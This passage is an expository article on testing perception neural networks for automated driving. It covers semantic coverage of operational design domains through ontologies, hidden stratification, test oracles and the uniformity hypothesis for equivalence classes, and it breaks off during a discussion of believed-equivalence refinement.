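# Testing deep-learning perception: semantic coverage of the operating domain and the search for corner cases

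## Why a perception network is hard to test

A perception network is a deep neural network that turns sensor data, here mostly camera images, into statements about the world such as "pedestrian here". Some classify, giving one label to a whole image. Others detect objects, marking each with a box and a name, or segment the image, giving every pixel a label such as road, vehicle or person. Driver assistance, automated trains and medical imaging use them.

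Testing a perception network means running it on chosen inputs and judging from the outputs whether it is good enough for its job. Choosing the inputs is the hard part, because nobody can write down in advance everything the network should do. Testers have two main methods. One is to describe the conditions of use in a formal vocabulary, use that description to divide all possible inputs into classes, and check that the tests reach every relevant class. The other is to alter inputs systematically and look for the ones on which the network fails.

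### What a test set measures, and what an average hides

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how the network fits into an automated vehicle's processing chain. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) deliver raw data. Perception software, typically built on machine learning, turns the data into a list of the objects around the vehicle, and other software uses that list to plan the driving. The list may, for example, understate a road user's speed, label a pedestrian as a cyclist, or omit a road user entirely. Testers call a missed object a false negative and a listed object that does not exist a false positive.

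Engineers build the network by training. They collect images together with the correct answers, the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on as many of these images as possible. A good result on the training images proves little, since a network can reproduce them and still fail on new ones. So the engineers hold back some labelled images from training and score the network on those. This held-out collection is the test set, and the most common score is accuracy, which Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, write as

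$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of test cases with a correct response}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of all test cases.

Average accuracy does not show where the errors are. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images with one person in each, and 50 of these people use a wheelchair. A network that finds 9,900 of the 9,950 people on foot and none of the wheelchair users has an accuracy of 99%. A network that misses 100 people with no pattern also scores 99%. Removing the 50 wheelchair images from the test set raises the first network's score to about 99.5%, although it still cannot detect wheelchair users. A rarer group may be missing from the test set by chance. If one image in 10,000 shows the group, a random test set of 10,000 images will contain no example of it more than a third of the time.

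Researchers in medical imaging have measured this effect in real systems and call it hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients, mostly where the subset was rare, badly labelled, hard to distinguish or tied to a misleading cue. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) retells the case of a well-known chest X-ray model that was substantially worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. A drain is the common treatment, so the images without one are likely to show patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

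The obvious remedy is to score each group separately. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) recommends doing this by patient group, medical characteristics and scanning equipment. It also notes that identifying the groups at risk is a major challenge and takes extensive knowledge of the use case. Testers can measure how many wheelchair users a network misses only if they have first thought to treat them as a group.

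### No specification, no line to repair, often no oracle

The methods software engineers have used for decades to test complicated programs depend on much that a perception network lacks, beginning with a specification. A requirements document can state what a brake controller must do at a given speed, but nobody can state in the same way which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network on examples. The missing specification also causes difficulties for safety standards. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, is based on the implicit assumption that all functionality has a specification. Hoss and colleagues report the view that a perception system cannot be fully specified, except in the sense that its developers can define a training set, and that tests of it therefore remain incomplete in general.

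A perception network is also hard to repair. When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it and runs the test again. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that a deep network has no such line, only a multitude of parameters, and nobody knows what each one means. The developers can retrain the network, but retraining may change many parameters at once, and the network may then get an image wrong that it got right before.

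A single failed test is also less informative than it is in ordinary software. Wiesbrock argues that a network that mistakes a photograph of a panda for a gibbon is not necessarily defective, since researchers seem able to find such counterexamples for any network, and one error in 10,000 cases may well be acceptable. On this view, testers can interpret results only statistically, over many cases. That seems right for estimating an error rate, but a single failure is still a useful clue. If a network misses one wheelchair user, the tester has good reason to photograph more wheelchair users, even though one miss reveals little about the overall rate.

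Testing a perception network also requires a way to decide whether an output is wrong. Testers call this a test oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues trace to work by William Howden in 1978 in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They formally define an oracle as a partial function from test activities (in the simplest case, an input and the observed response) to true or false. It is partial because it may be undefined for some cases. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle accepts output $o$ for input $i$ if $o = i^2$. No such formula exists for a street photograph, so a person usually has to label it. Labelling costs money, and Barr and colleagues treat that cost as a research problem in its own right.

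Human labels can also be wrong. Barr and colleagues define the ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. (In machine learning, "ground truth" often means the labels themselves.) A real oracle is sound if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts. If a labeller overlooks a distant pedestrian, the oracle is neither sound nor complete, because the test passes a network that misses the pedestrian and fails one that finds him. Hoss and colleagues describe road tests in which a second, better set of sensors observes the same scene and serves as the reference, but the verdict then depends on the quality of those sensors.

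*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) still gives machine-learning components as a typical example of systems whose correct output is not readily known.

### Equivalence partitioning in ordinary software

Ordinary programs, too, have more possible inputs than anyone can try. The standard answer is equivalence partitioning, which the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), a body that certifies software testers, explains in a basic text, the *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024). The tester divides the data into non-empty partitions that do not overlap, expecting the program to process all members of a partition in the same way. If one value exposes a defect, any other value from its partition should expose the same defect, so one test per partition is enough. Coverage is the number of partitions that at least one test exercises, divided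 by the number that the tester has identified.

Wiesbrock and Großmann illustrate the idea with a car's braking system. They split one of its inputs, speed, into four ranges: 0 to 5 km/h, 5 to 30, 30 to 80, and 80 to 200. They assume that tests at any two speeds in the same range have the same outcome, which they call the uniformity hypothesis. A test at 3.1 km/h would then have the same outcome as one at 4.9 km/h, and a test at 35 km/h the same as one at 72. Under this assumption, four tests, one per range, are enough to represent every speed the car can reach.

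Brakes also depend on the road and on visibility. If the tester distinguishes three road surfaces and three states of visibility, there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. The weakest criterion in the ISTQB syllabus, Each Choice coverage, requires only that every range appear in some test, which four well-chosen tests can achieve. Testing every combination takes 36 tests here, but a street scene with twenty attributes of four values each has about 1.1 trillion combinations.

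Camera images are also harder to divide into test classes than the inputs to a brake controller. The controller receives speed as a number, and the tester can often take sensible ranges from the requirements. An image is a grid of pixels with no field for "rain" or "wheelchair", so the tester has to supply those terms with an ontology. This is a formal description of the things, attributes and relations that can occur in the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Each combination of attribute values that the ontology allows defines one class of images, just as a range of speeds defines one class of braking tests.

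### Three things that test data should cover

*A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) was an early attempt to organise the subject. Schwalbe and Schels observed that the methods ISO 26262 suggests are not sufficient for systems based on machine learning, so they collected the methods then available and sorted them by the phase of development in which they are used. For test data, they distinguish coverage of the input space, of known experience, and of the model's behaviour.

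Covering the input space means having tests for all the kinds of scene that can occur, described in human terms such as night and day, dry and wet, or crowded and empty. Covering experience means including the situations that people already know to be difficult, for instance from earlier failures. Covering the model's behaviour means choosing tests by the network's internal activity, so that they exercise the different features it has learned, including any that people have no word for. A test set can cover one of these well and another badly. For example, a collection of every difficult scene that engineers remember may not include an ordinary wet afternoon, and a set balanced across weather and lighting conditions may leave a large part of the network untested.

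Schwalbe still used nearly the same division in a 2023 talk, *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, but labelled its parts semantic features, experience and learned features. Semantic coverage, the share of the classes allowed by the ontology that a test set contains, belongs to the input space. Metrics such as neuron coverage, which measure how much of the network a test set activates, belong to the behaviour of the model.

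### The coverage argument in five premises

Semantic coverage is a property of a test set, but a manufacturer or regulator wants to know whether the network will work in its operating domain. The argument from coverage to performance is roughly that the ontology divides the domain into classes, the tests reach all of the classes or all of the combinations that matter, and the network performs well on the tests, so it will perform well in use. This conclusion follows only if five conditions hold.

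1. The ontology lists everything that affects performance. If the network does worse on people in wheelchairs, the ontology has an attribute on which a wheelchair user and a person on foot differ.
2. Members of a class are alike for the network. Once all the attributes are fixed, it makes no difference which image of the class the tester picks.
3. Covering combinations of a few attributes is enough. Tests that contain every pair of values, say, or every triple, also bring out the failures that matter among the full combinations.
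4. Test inputs belong to their classes and carry correct labels. An image that counts as "fog, pedestrian" does show fog and a pedestrian, and the oracle has the right answer for it.
5. Results on the tests carry over to operation. The performance that the tester measures tells us how the network will perform on the inputs it meets in use.

The second premise groups an unlimited number of images into a finite number of classes, and the third reduces that number to one a project can test. The other premises connect the classes to the real world. In the wheelchair example, an ontology without an attribute for wheelchairs would classify all 10,000 people without regard to wheelchair use, so a tester could reach full coverage with photographs only of people on foot.

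Few authors write out all five premises, but people who work on safety know most of them as practical worries. Wiesbrock and Großmann require a test set to be complete, representative of the real distribution of scenes, and large enough for valid statistical statements. Completeness relates to the first three premises, and the other two requirements relate to the fifth. Schwalbe's list of safety concerns specific to deep networks includes an inadequate specification of the ODD, wrong or missing labels, unrepresentative data, and a shift in the data over time. These closely match the first, fourth and fifth premises. Schwalbe also lists brittleness, the tendency of a network's output to change when its input changes slightly, which relates to the second premise.

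A tester can also search for failures directly, instead of trying to fill every class and reasoning from the passes. The tester takes an input that the network handles correctly, adds fog or moves the pedestrian, and keeps changing the input until the output is wrong. The aim is often to find corner cases, which are inputs that are rare, unforeseen or likely to cause an error. One confirmed failure refutes the claim that the network handles every member of a class, and the tester can find it without a complete list of classes. The tester still needs an oracle, because someone has to establish that the altered image shows a pedestrian.

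## Describing the operating domain with an ontology

Before testers can check which classes a test set covers, someone has to describe the operational design domain (ODD) and divide it into classes. Wiesbrock quotes a definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses nearly the same wording for any component built on machine learning.

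An ODD also restricts an automated driving system, which should engage only inside its declared domain (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026, *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*). If the system meets conditions outside the domain, it should refuse to engage or begin a safe fallback.

People use the term "operating domain" loosely. According to Dario and colleagues, some use it to mean the conditions one would ideally expect, and others only the part that engineers can specify. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Andreas Richter, who manages ODD work at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, told an industry seminar in 2026 that the industry is not always clear about the vocabulary. Engineers also disagree about whether to describe the domain in terms of the scene (such as its weather or the position of the vehicle) or the image (such as its brightness and contrast).

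### From a list of attributes to an ontology

Take a detector that finds pedestrians in images from a car's camera. Its developers describe each case by five attributes:

- weather: clear, rain, snow, fog
- time: day, dusk, night
- road: urban, rural, motorway
- occlusion (how much of the person something else hides): none, partial, heavy
- clothing: light, dark, reflective, unusual

This plain list of attributes is enough for counting classes. Each class takes one value from each line, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 classes. But the list cannot represent that rain and snow are both precipitation, or that some values do not occur together.

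A taxonomy adds a hierarchy of kinds. Rain and snow are kinds of precipitation, for example, and developers can add drizzle under rain without changing anything else. But a taxonomy does not describe how a pedestrian relates to a parked van.

Testers in the car industry often use a classification tree. Each split divides some aspect of the domain into classes that do not overlap, and a test case takes one class from every split that applies. A split can apply to just one class of another split, so the tree can separate thin from dense fog without doing so for clear weather. The tree is less suited to describing relations between objects in different branches. If a pedestrian stands behind a van, for example, "behind" belongs to neither the pedestrian's branch nor the van's.

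An ontology can express all of this. *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2017) uses a common definition of an ontology as "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". In practice, it is a file in a logical language, usually the Web Ontology Language (OWL), with two parts. The terminological box holds general knowledge: the kinds of things, their attributes, the relations between them, and the rules. The assertional box holds the facts of one particular scene. A program called a reasoner can draw conclusions from both. For example, if the terminological box rules out zebra crossings on motorways and the assertional box puts one there, the reasoner reports a contradiction.

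Some engineers use "taxonomy" and "ontology" differently. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat both as parts of the ODD. Their taxonomy is the set of parameters with their ranges, and their ontology is only the dependencies among the parameters, such as how a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed.

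An ordinary ontology can forbid snow at 30 °C, but it cannot express a tendency such as "it is warmer in summer than in winter" (Wiesbrock's example). Tendencies are statements about probabilities, so some researchers attach probabilities to the classes.

### Building the classes

The developers begin with the kinds of things that matter, in the example the pedestrian, the road and the surroundings. Then they give each its attributes. The pedestrian has clothing, the road has a type, and the surroundings have weather and time. Occlusion is harder to place because it arises from a relation in which some object stands between the camera and the pedestrian. The attribute records only the result of that relation, so the class is the same whether a van or a hedge hides the pedestrian.

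Describing the operating domain also requires deciding what counts as one case. A street image may show one person in full view wearing a light coat and another behind a car wearing dark clothes. If a case is one pedestrian in one image, this image counts towards two classes.

Several of the attributes are continuous, so developers have to divide them into ranges. They might call occlusion "none" if less than 5% of the body is hidden, "partial" up to 50%, and "heavy" above that. Any such division can put nearly identical images in different classes and very different ones in the same class. Here, 49% and 51% occlusion fall into different classes, while 51% and 95% share one. Ideally, the boundaries would lie where the network's performance changes, but nobody knows where that is before testing.

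Wiesbrock uses the same technique for a railway line. He describes a stretch of track as a list of parts, each with a range of lengths, a range of curve radii and a direction, left or right. He turns this abstract track into a concrete one by drawing lengths and radii at random from the ranges. The number of parts must also be limited, or there would be infinitely many classes. He works only with ontologies that assign every situation to exactly one class, and calls each class an abstract test case.

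The last step is to exclude combinations. Suppose the developers rule out fog at night. That removes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 classes, one for each combination of road, occlusion and clothing, and leaves 396. Fog does occur at night, but the developers have decided that the detector need not work then, so the car has to detect the fog and switch the detector off. A rule against snow at 30 °C would need no such precaution, because the two don't occur together. Recording the kind of each rule is useful because both kinds reduce the number of classes and so make full coverage easier to reach.

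Bagschik and colleagues turned to explicit rules after an earlier project on an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of motorways. In that project, they generated scenes by combining entries from a database, and many of the scenes were physically impossible or made no sense. The rules about which entries could go together existed only as exceptions in the code that combined them, where a safety reviewer could hardly trace them. The team therefore wrote an ontology of German motorways, taking much of its content from the official guidelines for road construction.

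Their program builds a scene in stages. It selects the elements of a permitted road layout, for example two lanes and a hard shoulder, and works out which elements are to the left or right of each other. Next it places vehicles at numbered positions in the lanes, in every possible arrangement. Then it infers what each vehicle could do. For instance, a vehicle can change lanes to the left only if there is a neighbouring lane on that side and no car in that lane is beside or ahead of it. Finally, the program adds the weather.

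Bagschik and colleagues' ontology had 284 classes, 762 logical axioms and 75 rules. For one three-lane motorway in good weather, with three vehicles and three positions per lane, it produced 1,016 scenes. That count excludes duplicates, such as scenes in which two cars of the same kind had swapped places; with them, there would have been more than three times as many. Separately, they generated 652 combinations of road layout and traffic rules without vehicles. If each allowed about as many arrangements of traffic as the three-lane motorway, there would be about 660,000 scenes before varying the weather.

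The paper lists several gaps in the ontology. Positions do not account for vehicle size, so a scene cannot have two motorcycles next to one truck. The first version has no roadworks, and the weather does not yet affect what vehicles may do. Some real roads also depart from the guidelines, and only recordings of real traffic can reveal these differences.

### Six layers of a traffic scene

Bagschik and colleagues organised their knowledge in five layers. Researchers working on highway scenarios later added a sixth, and *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) redefined all six for cities. The table shows the redefined layers and where the attributes of the pedestrian example belong.

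| Layer | What it contains | Attributes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance objects | Roads, markings, signs, traffic lights | Road |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails, street lamps, advertising boards | |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings, fallen trees | |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | Clothing |
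| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy roads | Weather, time |
| 6. Digital information | States of traffic lights, messages between vehicles | |

The layer definitions are precise enough to classify awkward cases, such as a falling tree. A standing tree belongs to layer 2. While it is falling, it has a trajectory and belongs to layer 4. Once it lies across the road, it is a temporary modification and belongs to layer 3.

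Scholtes and colleagues call their model a flat, informally specified taxonomy that an ontology could build on. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds such an ontology for urban traffic. The model's layers provide the top-level structure, and the ontology formally specifies the detailed entities, properties and relations.

The model is also a useful checklist for testers. The example has no attributes from layers 2 and 3, so a tester might ask about advertising boards that show life-size photographs of people, or about road workers standing among cones. It also has none from layer 6, but messages between vehicles don't affect a camera image.

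### What the standards settle

In August 2023, ISO published the first edition of ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying an ODD for automated driving (ISO, 2023). It sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and for the format manufacturers use to define an ODD with that taxonomy. The British Standards Institution (BSI) had published such a taxonomy in August 2020 in its specification PAS 1883. These taxonomies distinguish fixed elements such as roads and signs, changing ones such as weather and light, and moving ones such as pedestrians. ISO 34503 does not cover basic test procedures for ODD attributes or requirements for monitoring them, according to ISO's description of its scope. A company that follows the standard must therefore still decide for itself how many images of heavy rain are enough.

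ASAM, an association that develops technical standards for the vehicle industry, has gone further towards machine-readable files. It released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). OpenODD has a data model for taxonomies and rules that include or exclude conditions, so the definition of an operating domain can contain "no fog at night". ASAM has made less progress on a full ontology. It lists OpenXOntology, which would give its simulation standards common definitions and relations, as a concept for a future ontology, although the release does include an OWL file and worked examples.

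### What a camera needs that a traffic model leaves out

Scholtes and colleagues deliberately leave occlusion out of the table of layers because they want a description of the environment that is the same for every road user. Whether a van hides a pedestrian depends on where the observer is, but anyone using the description can calculate this from the positions of the objects. They similarly exclude the friction between tyre and road because it depends on the tyre as well as the road.

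That is a sensible choice for testing how a car plans its route through traffic, because route planning does not depend on what a pedestrian is wearing. Clothing does affect how well a perception network detects people, and much of what makes a person hard to detect also depends on the observer. A dark coat is easy to see against snow and hard to see against a hedge at dusk, because contrast depends on the person, the background, the light and the camera together. Glare depends on the sun's position relative to the camera's direction. Dirt on the lens and failing pixel rows are properties of the car, so a description of the street does not include them.

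Scholtes and colleagues expect that testing machine perception will require descriptions of reflections, contamination, and the materials of many objects, not only the material of the road surface. They doubt that all of these descriptions can remain independent of the observer.

One way to find such conditions is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers in the chemical industry use to examine plants. A team combines each parameter of a process with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than", and asks what each deviation would cause. Oliver Zendel and colleagues adapted the procedure to computer vision in 2015 as CV-HAZOP. They apply the guide words to the light sources, the medium the light passes through, the objects, and the observer, which is the camera. "Less" transparency of the medium leads the team to consider fog or smoke, and "more" light from a source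 leads it to consider glare. For the pedestrian detector, this would quickly identify low sun and a dirty lens, which are not among the five attributes. The guide words help only with parameters that the team has named, but having a fixed entry for the observer makes the camera difficult to forget.

In *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* (2022), Herrmann, Witt and colleagues proposed a method for building an ontology of perception, including the features that become important when a neural network does the perceiving. They used the ontology to determine which images to produce for a synthetic test set. The test set covered a scenario like those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars.

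The alternative is to define some attributes directly on the image. Brightness and contrast are easy to compute from pixels, and they capture part of what dusk, rain and a dirty lens have in common. Dario and colleagues describe work on camera-based aircraft landing that translates the ODD of the whole system into requirements on the images. They see this as difficult because the boundaries at the two levels do not always match. A well-lit street at night may give a brighter image than a forest road in the afternoon. For a perception test, it seems best to keep the scene attributes, which a customer or regulator can understand, and to add a few image attributes where the scene description clearly misses something.

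### Assigning images to classes

A class is useful for testing only if someone can tell which images belong to it. People usually tag photographs by hand, which is slow, and tags from different sources may not match. *Design and Implementation of an Ontology for Semantic Labeling and Testing* (2021) notes that most companies and large open datasets have their own definitions, with incompatible taxonomies. For example, an image tagged "dusk" in one dataset may be tagged "night" in another. A clock and a map can supply the time and the type of road without a human labeller, but they can't supply details such as clothing.

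Simulated images come with their tags, because the simulator uses those values to draw the scene. In *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, Bogdoll et al. (2022) automatically convert ontologies into runnable simulation scenarios. However, the tags describe the simulated scene and may not match what is visible in the image. For example, a simulator may record "rain" when the drops are too faint to see, or tag a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a bus.

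A newer option is to ask a vision-language model, a general AI system that takes images and text as input. Ünal and colleagues tested four of these models on 232 concepts from an extended ODD taxonomy, with ten images per concept and no special training. Each image had one correct label, its most prominent concept. They scored each model by recall, the share of images for which it gave that label.

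| Model | All 232 concepts | Road markings | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The instructions mattered as much as the model. When Ünal and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the concepts in one flat list, its recall was 0.40. Recall rose to 0.73 when they split the task among five expert roles, such as one for weather and one for signs, and asked for step-by-step reasoning against written criteria. It was only 0.22 when the model first determined the type of street and then chose only from labels that suited it. They attribute this to mistakes in the first step that carried over into the second, which could also happen in other methods that tag images by working down a taxonomy.

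Ünal and colleagues consider the results too weak for use on board a car but good enough for offline work under human supervision. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The test also left out pedestrians and other moving objects, and most of its images show daytime scenes, so it shows little about how well a model would tag clothing or occlusion at night.

Recall also does not measure how often a model reports something that is not in the image. To measure this, Ünal and colleagues used Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street images with coarser categories. On these images, 82% of the elements that GPT-4o reported were correct, compared with 71% for Gemini.

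Such false reports are the more dangerous kind of error for a coverage figure. Suppose a test set contains no heavily occluded pedestrian in unusual clothing on a rural road in snow at night, but has 300 cases that differ only in that the clothing is dark. If the tagger mistakes dark clothing for unusual clothing 1% of the time, the chance that it puts at least one of the 300 in the empty class, leading the tester to count that class as covered, is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Adding more images makes this worse, since each one could be put in an empty class by mistake.

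Tagging errors can also remove genuine examples from a class. If a tagger gets each of the five attributes right 95% of the time, independently, it assigns only $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of cases to the right class. A class with a single genuine example therefore has a 23% chance of losing that example. With large test sets, the inflation probably outweighs these losses, because common classes have many images that can be mistagged into rare ones.

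A person can remedy this by looking at the images in each sparsely filled class and confirming that at least one belongs there. With 396 classes, this would take perhaps a day.

### Who can know that the list is complete?

The coverage argument starts from the premise that the ontology lists everything that affects performance. Adding a catch-all value makes a list formally complete but does not satisfy this premise, because the list can still omit wheelchairs, for instance. In the example, the clothing value "unusual" ensures that every pedestrian has a class. But a person in a carnival costume and one wrapped in a foil blanket share that value, so one image of either is enough to fill a class.

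Experts cannot establish that an ontology is complete just by thinking about the domain. Christensen and colleagues observe that descriptions of complex domains are often incomplete, and that the connections between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand when they involve something like weather. Dario and colleagues add that developers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the domain. On this view, developers use a neural network because they lack the specification that a complete ontology would provide.

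That objection seems too strong, because testers can list the conditions that make pedestrians hard to see without defining which pixels make up a pedestrian, which is a far harder task. They still cannot prove that the list is complete, but they can discover omissions. For example, if a network misses 2% of the people in one class of the ontology but 40% of those with umbrellas, umbrellas belong in the ontology, though someone has to look at the missed people to notice the umbrellas.

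Making an ontology more complete can also make it too large to use. Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of classes, so ten of them would turn 396 classes into 405,504. Any usable ontology will therefore leave out attributes that its makers know about, as well as those they have overlooked.

Still, an explicit list is easier to criticise than a collection of images. Bagschik and colleagues say a main advantage of their method is that engineers need to review only the knowledge base, not the scenes it generates. A reviewer who reads the pedestrian detector's five attributes can quickly notice that wheelchairs are missing, but to find the same gap in 10,000 photographs, they would have to look through them with wheelchairs already in mind.

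Christensen and colleagues propose to avoid the dependence on experts by deriving the ODD from recorded data. They treat each recorded operating condition as a point $x_i$ in a space with one axis per parameter, such as altitude, speed or visibility. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition $x$ then receives the overall affinity

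$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

and counts as inside the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. Two recorded points that contribute 0.6 and 0.5 give $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, so a condition between them can pass a threshold of 0.7 that neither point would reach alone. If the data include conditions known to lie outside the ODD, the algorithm shrinks the nearby bells until all of these fall well below the threshold. Christensen and colleagues prove that the region approaches the true one in volume under stated assumptions, and they try the method on synthetic benchmarks and an aviation case.

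The method can find dependencies between parameters, which experts do badly. For example, it can find that low visibility occurs only with low speed, without anyone having written that rule. But it takes the list of attributes as given. If nobody recorded whether pedestrians used wheelchairs, there is no wheelchair axis, and more data won't create one. The method finds the shape of the domain within that list, whereas the first premise concerns the list itself. The method also assumes continuous parameters, which suits altitude better than clothing. And because recordings cover only conditions a system has already met, the region may exclude rare conditions that the developers want to include.

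Data and expertise therefore complement each other. Bagschik and colleagues recommend using their ontology alongside the analysis of real traffic. Engineers can use that analysis to find roads that don't meet the guidelines, then write new rules for them.

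## When one input can stand for a whole class

The ontology for the pedestrian detector divides the operating domain into 396 classes, and each class contains more images than anyone could test. A tester therefore runs a few images from each class, sometimes only one, and assumes that the network would treat the rest the same way. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what makes two images equivalent.

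### Same description and same behaviour

Two scenes belong to the same class if and only if they agree on every attribute in the ontology. If $a_i(s)$ is the value of attribute $i$ in scene $s$, and there are $m$ attributes, then

$$s \sim t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a_i(s) = a_i(t)\ \text{ for all } i = 1, \dots, m$$

Wiesbrock defines classes of railway scenes in this way. The rule is an equivalence relation, which means that every scene is equivalent to itself, the order of the two scenes does not matter, and if $s$ is equivalent to $t$ and $t$ to $u$, then $s$ is equivalent to $u$. These properties guarantee that every scene belongs to exactly one class. A rule such as "looks much the same" would not guarantee this, because it lacks the third property. Photographs taken a minute apart look much the same, but in a long enough series the first can show noon and the last midnight.

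This relation compares images by their descriptions, but a tester wants to know how the network behaves on them. Two images are equivalent in behaviour if the network gets both right or both wrong, so there are only two behavioural classes. A tester can read an image's ontology class from its tags, but has to run the network and check the output to learn whether the network fails on that image.

One test per ontology class is enough if, within each class, the network succeeds on every input or fails on every input. The ontology does not guarantee this, because its attributes were chosen to be meaningful to people, while the network learned from pixels without using the ontology.

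### Two forms of the uniformity hypothesis

The classical uniformity hypothesis, that every member of a class gives the same test result, is often plausible for a brake controller. If the program only compares the speed with 30 km/h and 80 km/h, it runs the same lines of code for all speeds in between. By contrast, a perception network has no explicit threshold between day and dusk.

For systems built on machine learning, Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore replace the hypothesis with a statistical one: all tests in a class $P$ have the same probability of failure, $p_P$. Running a test from the class is then like tossing a coin that comes up "fail" with probability $p_P$.

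In this version, $p_P$ has to be the chance that an image drawn at random from the class fails, because most perception networks always give the same output for the same image, so any particular image fails either always or never. Every class has such an average failure rate, however mixed its members are, so the hypothesis is meaningful only if the rate is also about the same in different parts of the class. For example, if the network misses 3% of the people in a class when they are photographed in Hamburg, it should also miss about 3% of the people in that class photographed in Munich. Wiesbrock's 2026 wording fits this reading, since it requires a failure rate that is likely to be equal across samples from the same class.

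The statistical form is more plausible than the classical one but less convenient, because one passed test no longer represents the whole class. A network that misses one person in five will still pass most single tests.

### A subgroup inside a class

The class of partly hidden pedestrians in dark clothing on an urban road on a clear day can include an image of a man walking past a white wall and an image of a man crouching in front of a dark hedge to tie his shoe. Both belong to the class because the ontology has no attribute for pose or background, but the network may well detect the first man and miss the second. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, give a similar example for vehicles. Experts might put all images of sunny weather and straight roads in one class, then find that the network misses a white car because snow still covers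 the road.

Suppose that crouching people make up 5% of the class and that the network misses all of them. A tester who draws 20 images from the class at random gets none of a crouching person with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So in more than a third of such tests, the network passes all 20 images and the tester misses the problem. With one image per class, the minimum for full semantic coverage, the chance of missing the subgroup is 95%. To reduce it to 5%, the tester needs 59 images. If all 396 classes contained a subgroup of this size, a test set with 20 images per class would miss the subgroup in about 142 classes on average.

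These figures assume independent draws. Twenty consecutive frames from one video show the same person in nearly the same pose, so they provide little more evidence than one image.

Even if the sample includes a crouching person, the tester will most likely see one failure in 20, which looks like an ordinary error rate of 5%.

Wiesbrock gives an example in which an average hides a subgroup's higher miss rate, even with perfect measurement. A system must miss no more than one person in $10^8$ on the railway tracks. It misses people with light skin in $10^{-10}$ of cases and people with dark skin in $2 \cdot 10^{-8}$. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about $10^{-8}$, so the system roughly meets the requirement while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock proposes adding skin colour to the ontology and requiring the same limit for each group.

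Adding an attribute does not help with adversarial examples. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe them as pairs of images that are close by a measure matching human ideas of similarity, but in which the network recognises the obstacle in only one. For example, a network mistook a panda for a gibbon after researchers added noise to the photograph that was too faint for people to notice. Both images in an adversarial pair have the same weather, road, clothing and pose, so any ontology in human terms puts them in the same class.

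Adversarial examples therefore refute the classical hypothesis for every class in which they occur, but they weaken the statistical form much less. A camera on an ordinary street is very unlikely to record exactly the pattern of noise that causes the error, so these images may add almost nothing to the failure rate unless an attacker can alter what the camera records.

### Splitting a class after a counterexample

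Cheng and Yan accept that experts will often be wrong about which inputs are alike. They treat each class as provisional and revise it when a test contradicts it.

Let $f$ be the network, $D$ the set of tests so far, and $evl$ a function that evaluates the network's output on an input, for instance as correct or incorrect. The network demonstrates *believed equivalence* on $D$ if, for all $x$ and $y$ in $D$,

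$$x \sim y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad evl(x, f(x)) = evl(y, f(y))$$

This is the classical uniformity hypothesis, restricted to tests already run. The restriction makes the condition possible to check, but also weak. A test set with exactly one image in each class satisfies it automatically, because no class contains two results that could differ. The condition also requires only that the results within a class agree, so a class in which the network misses every pedestrian satisfies it too.

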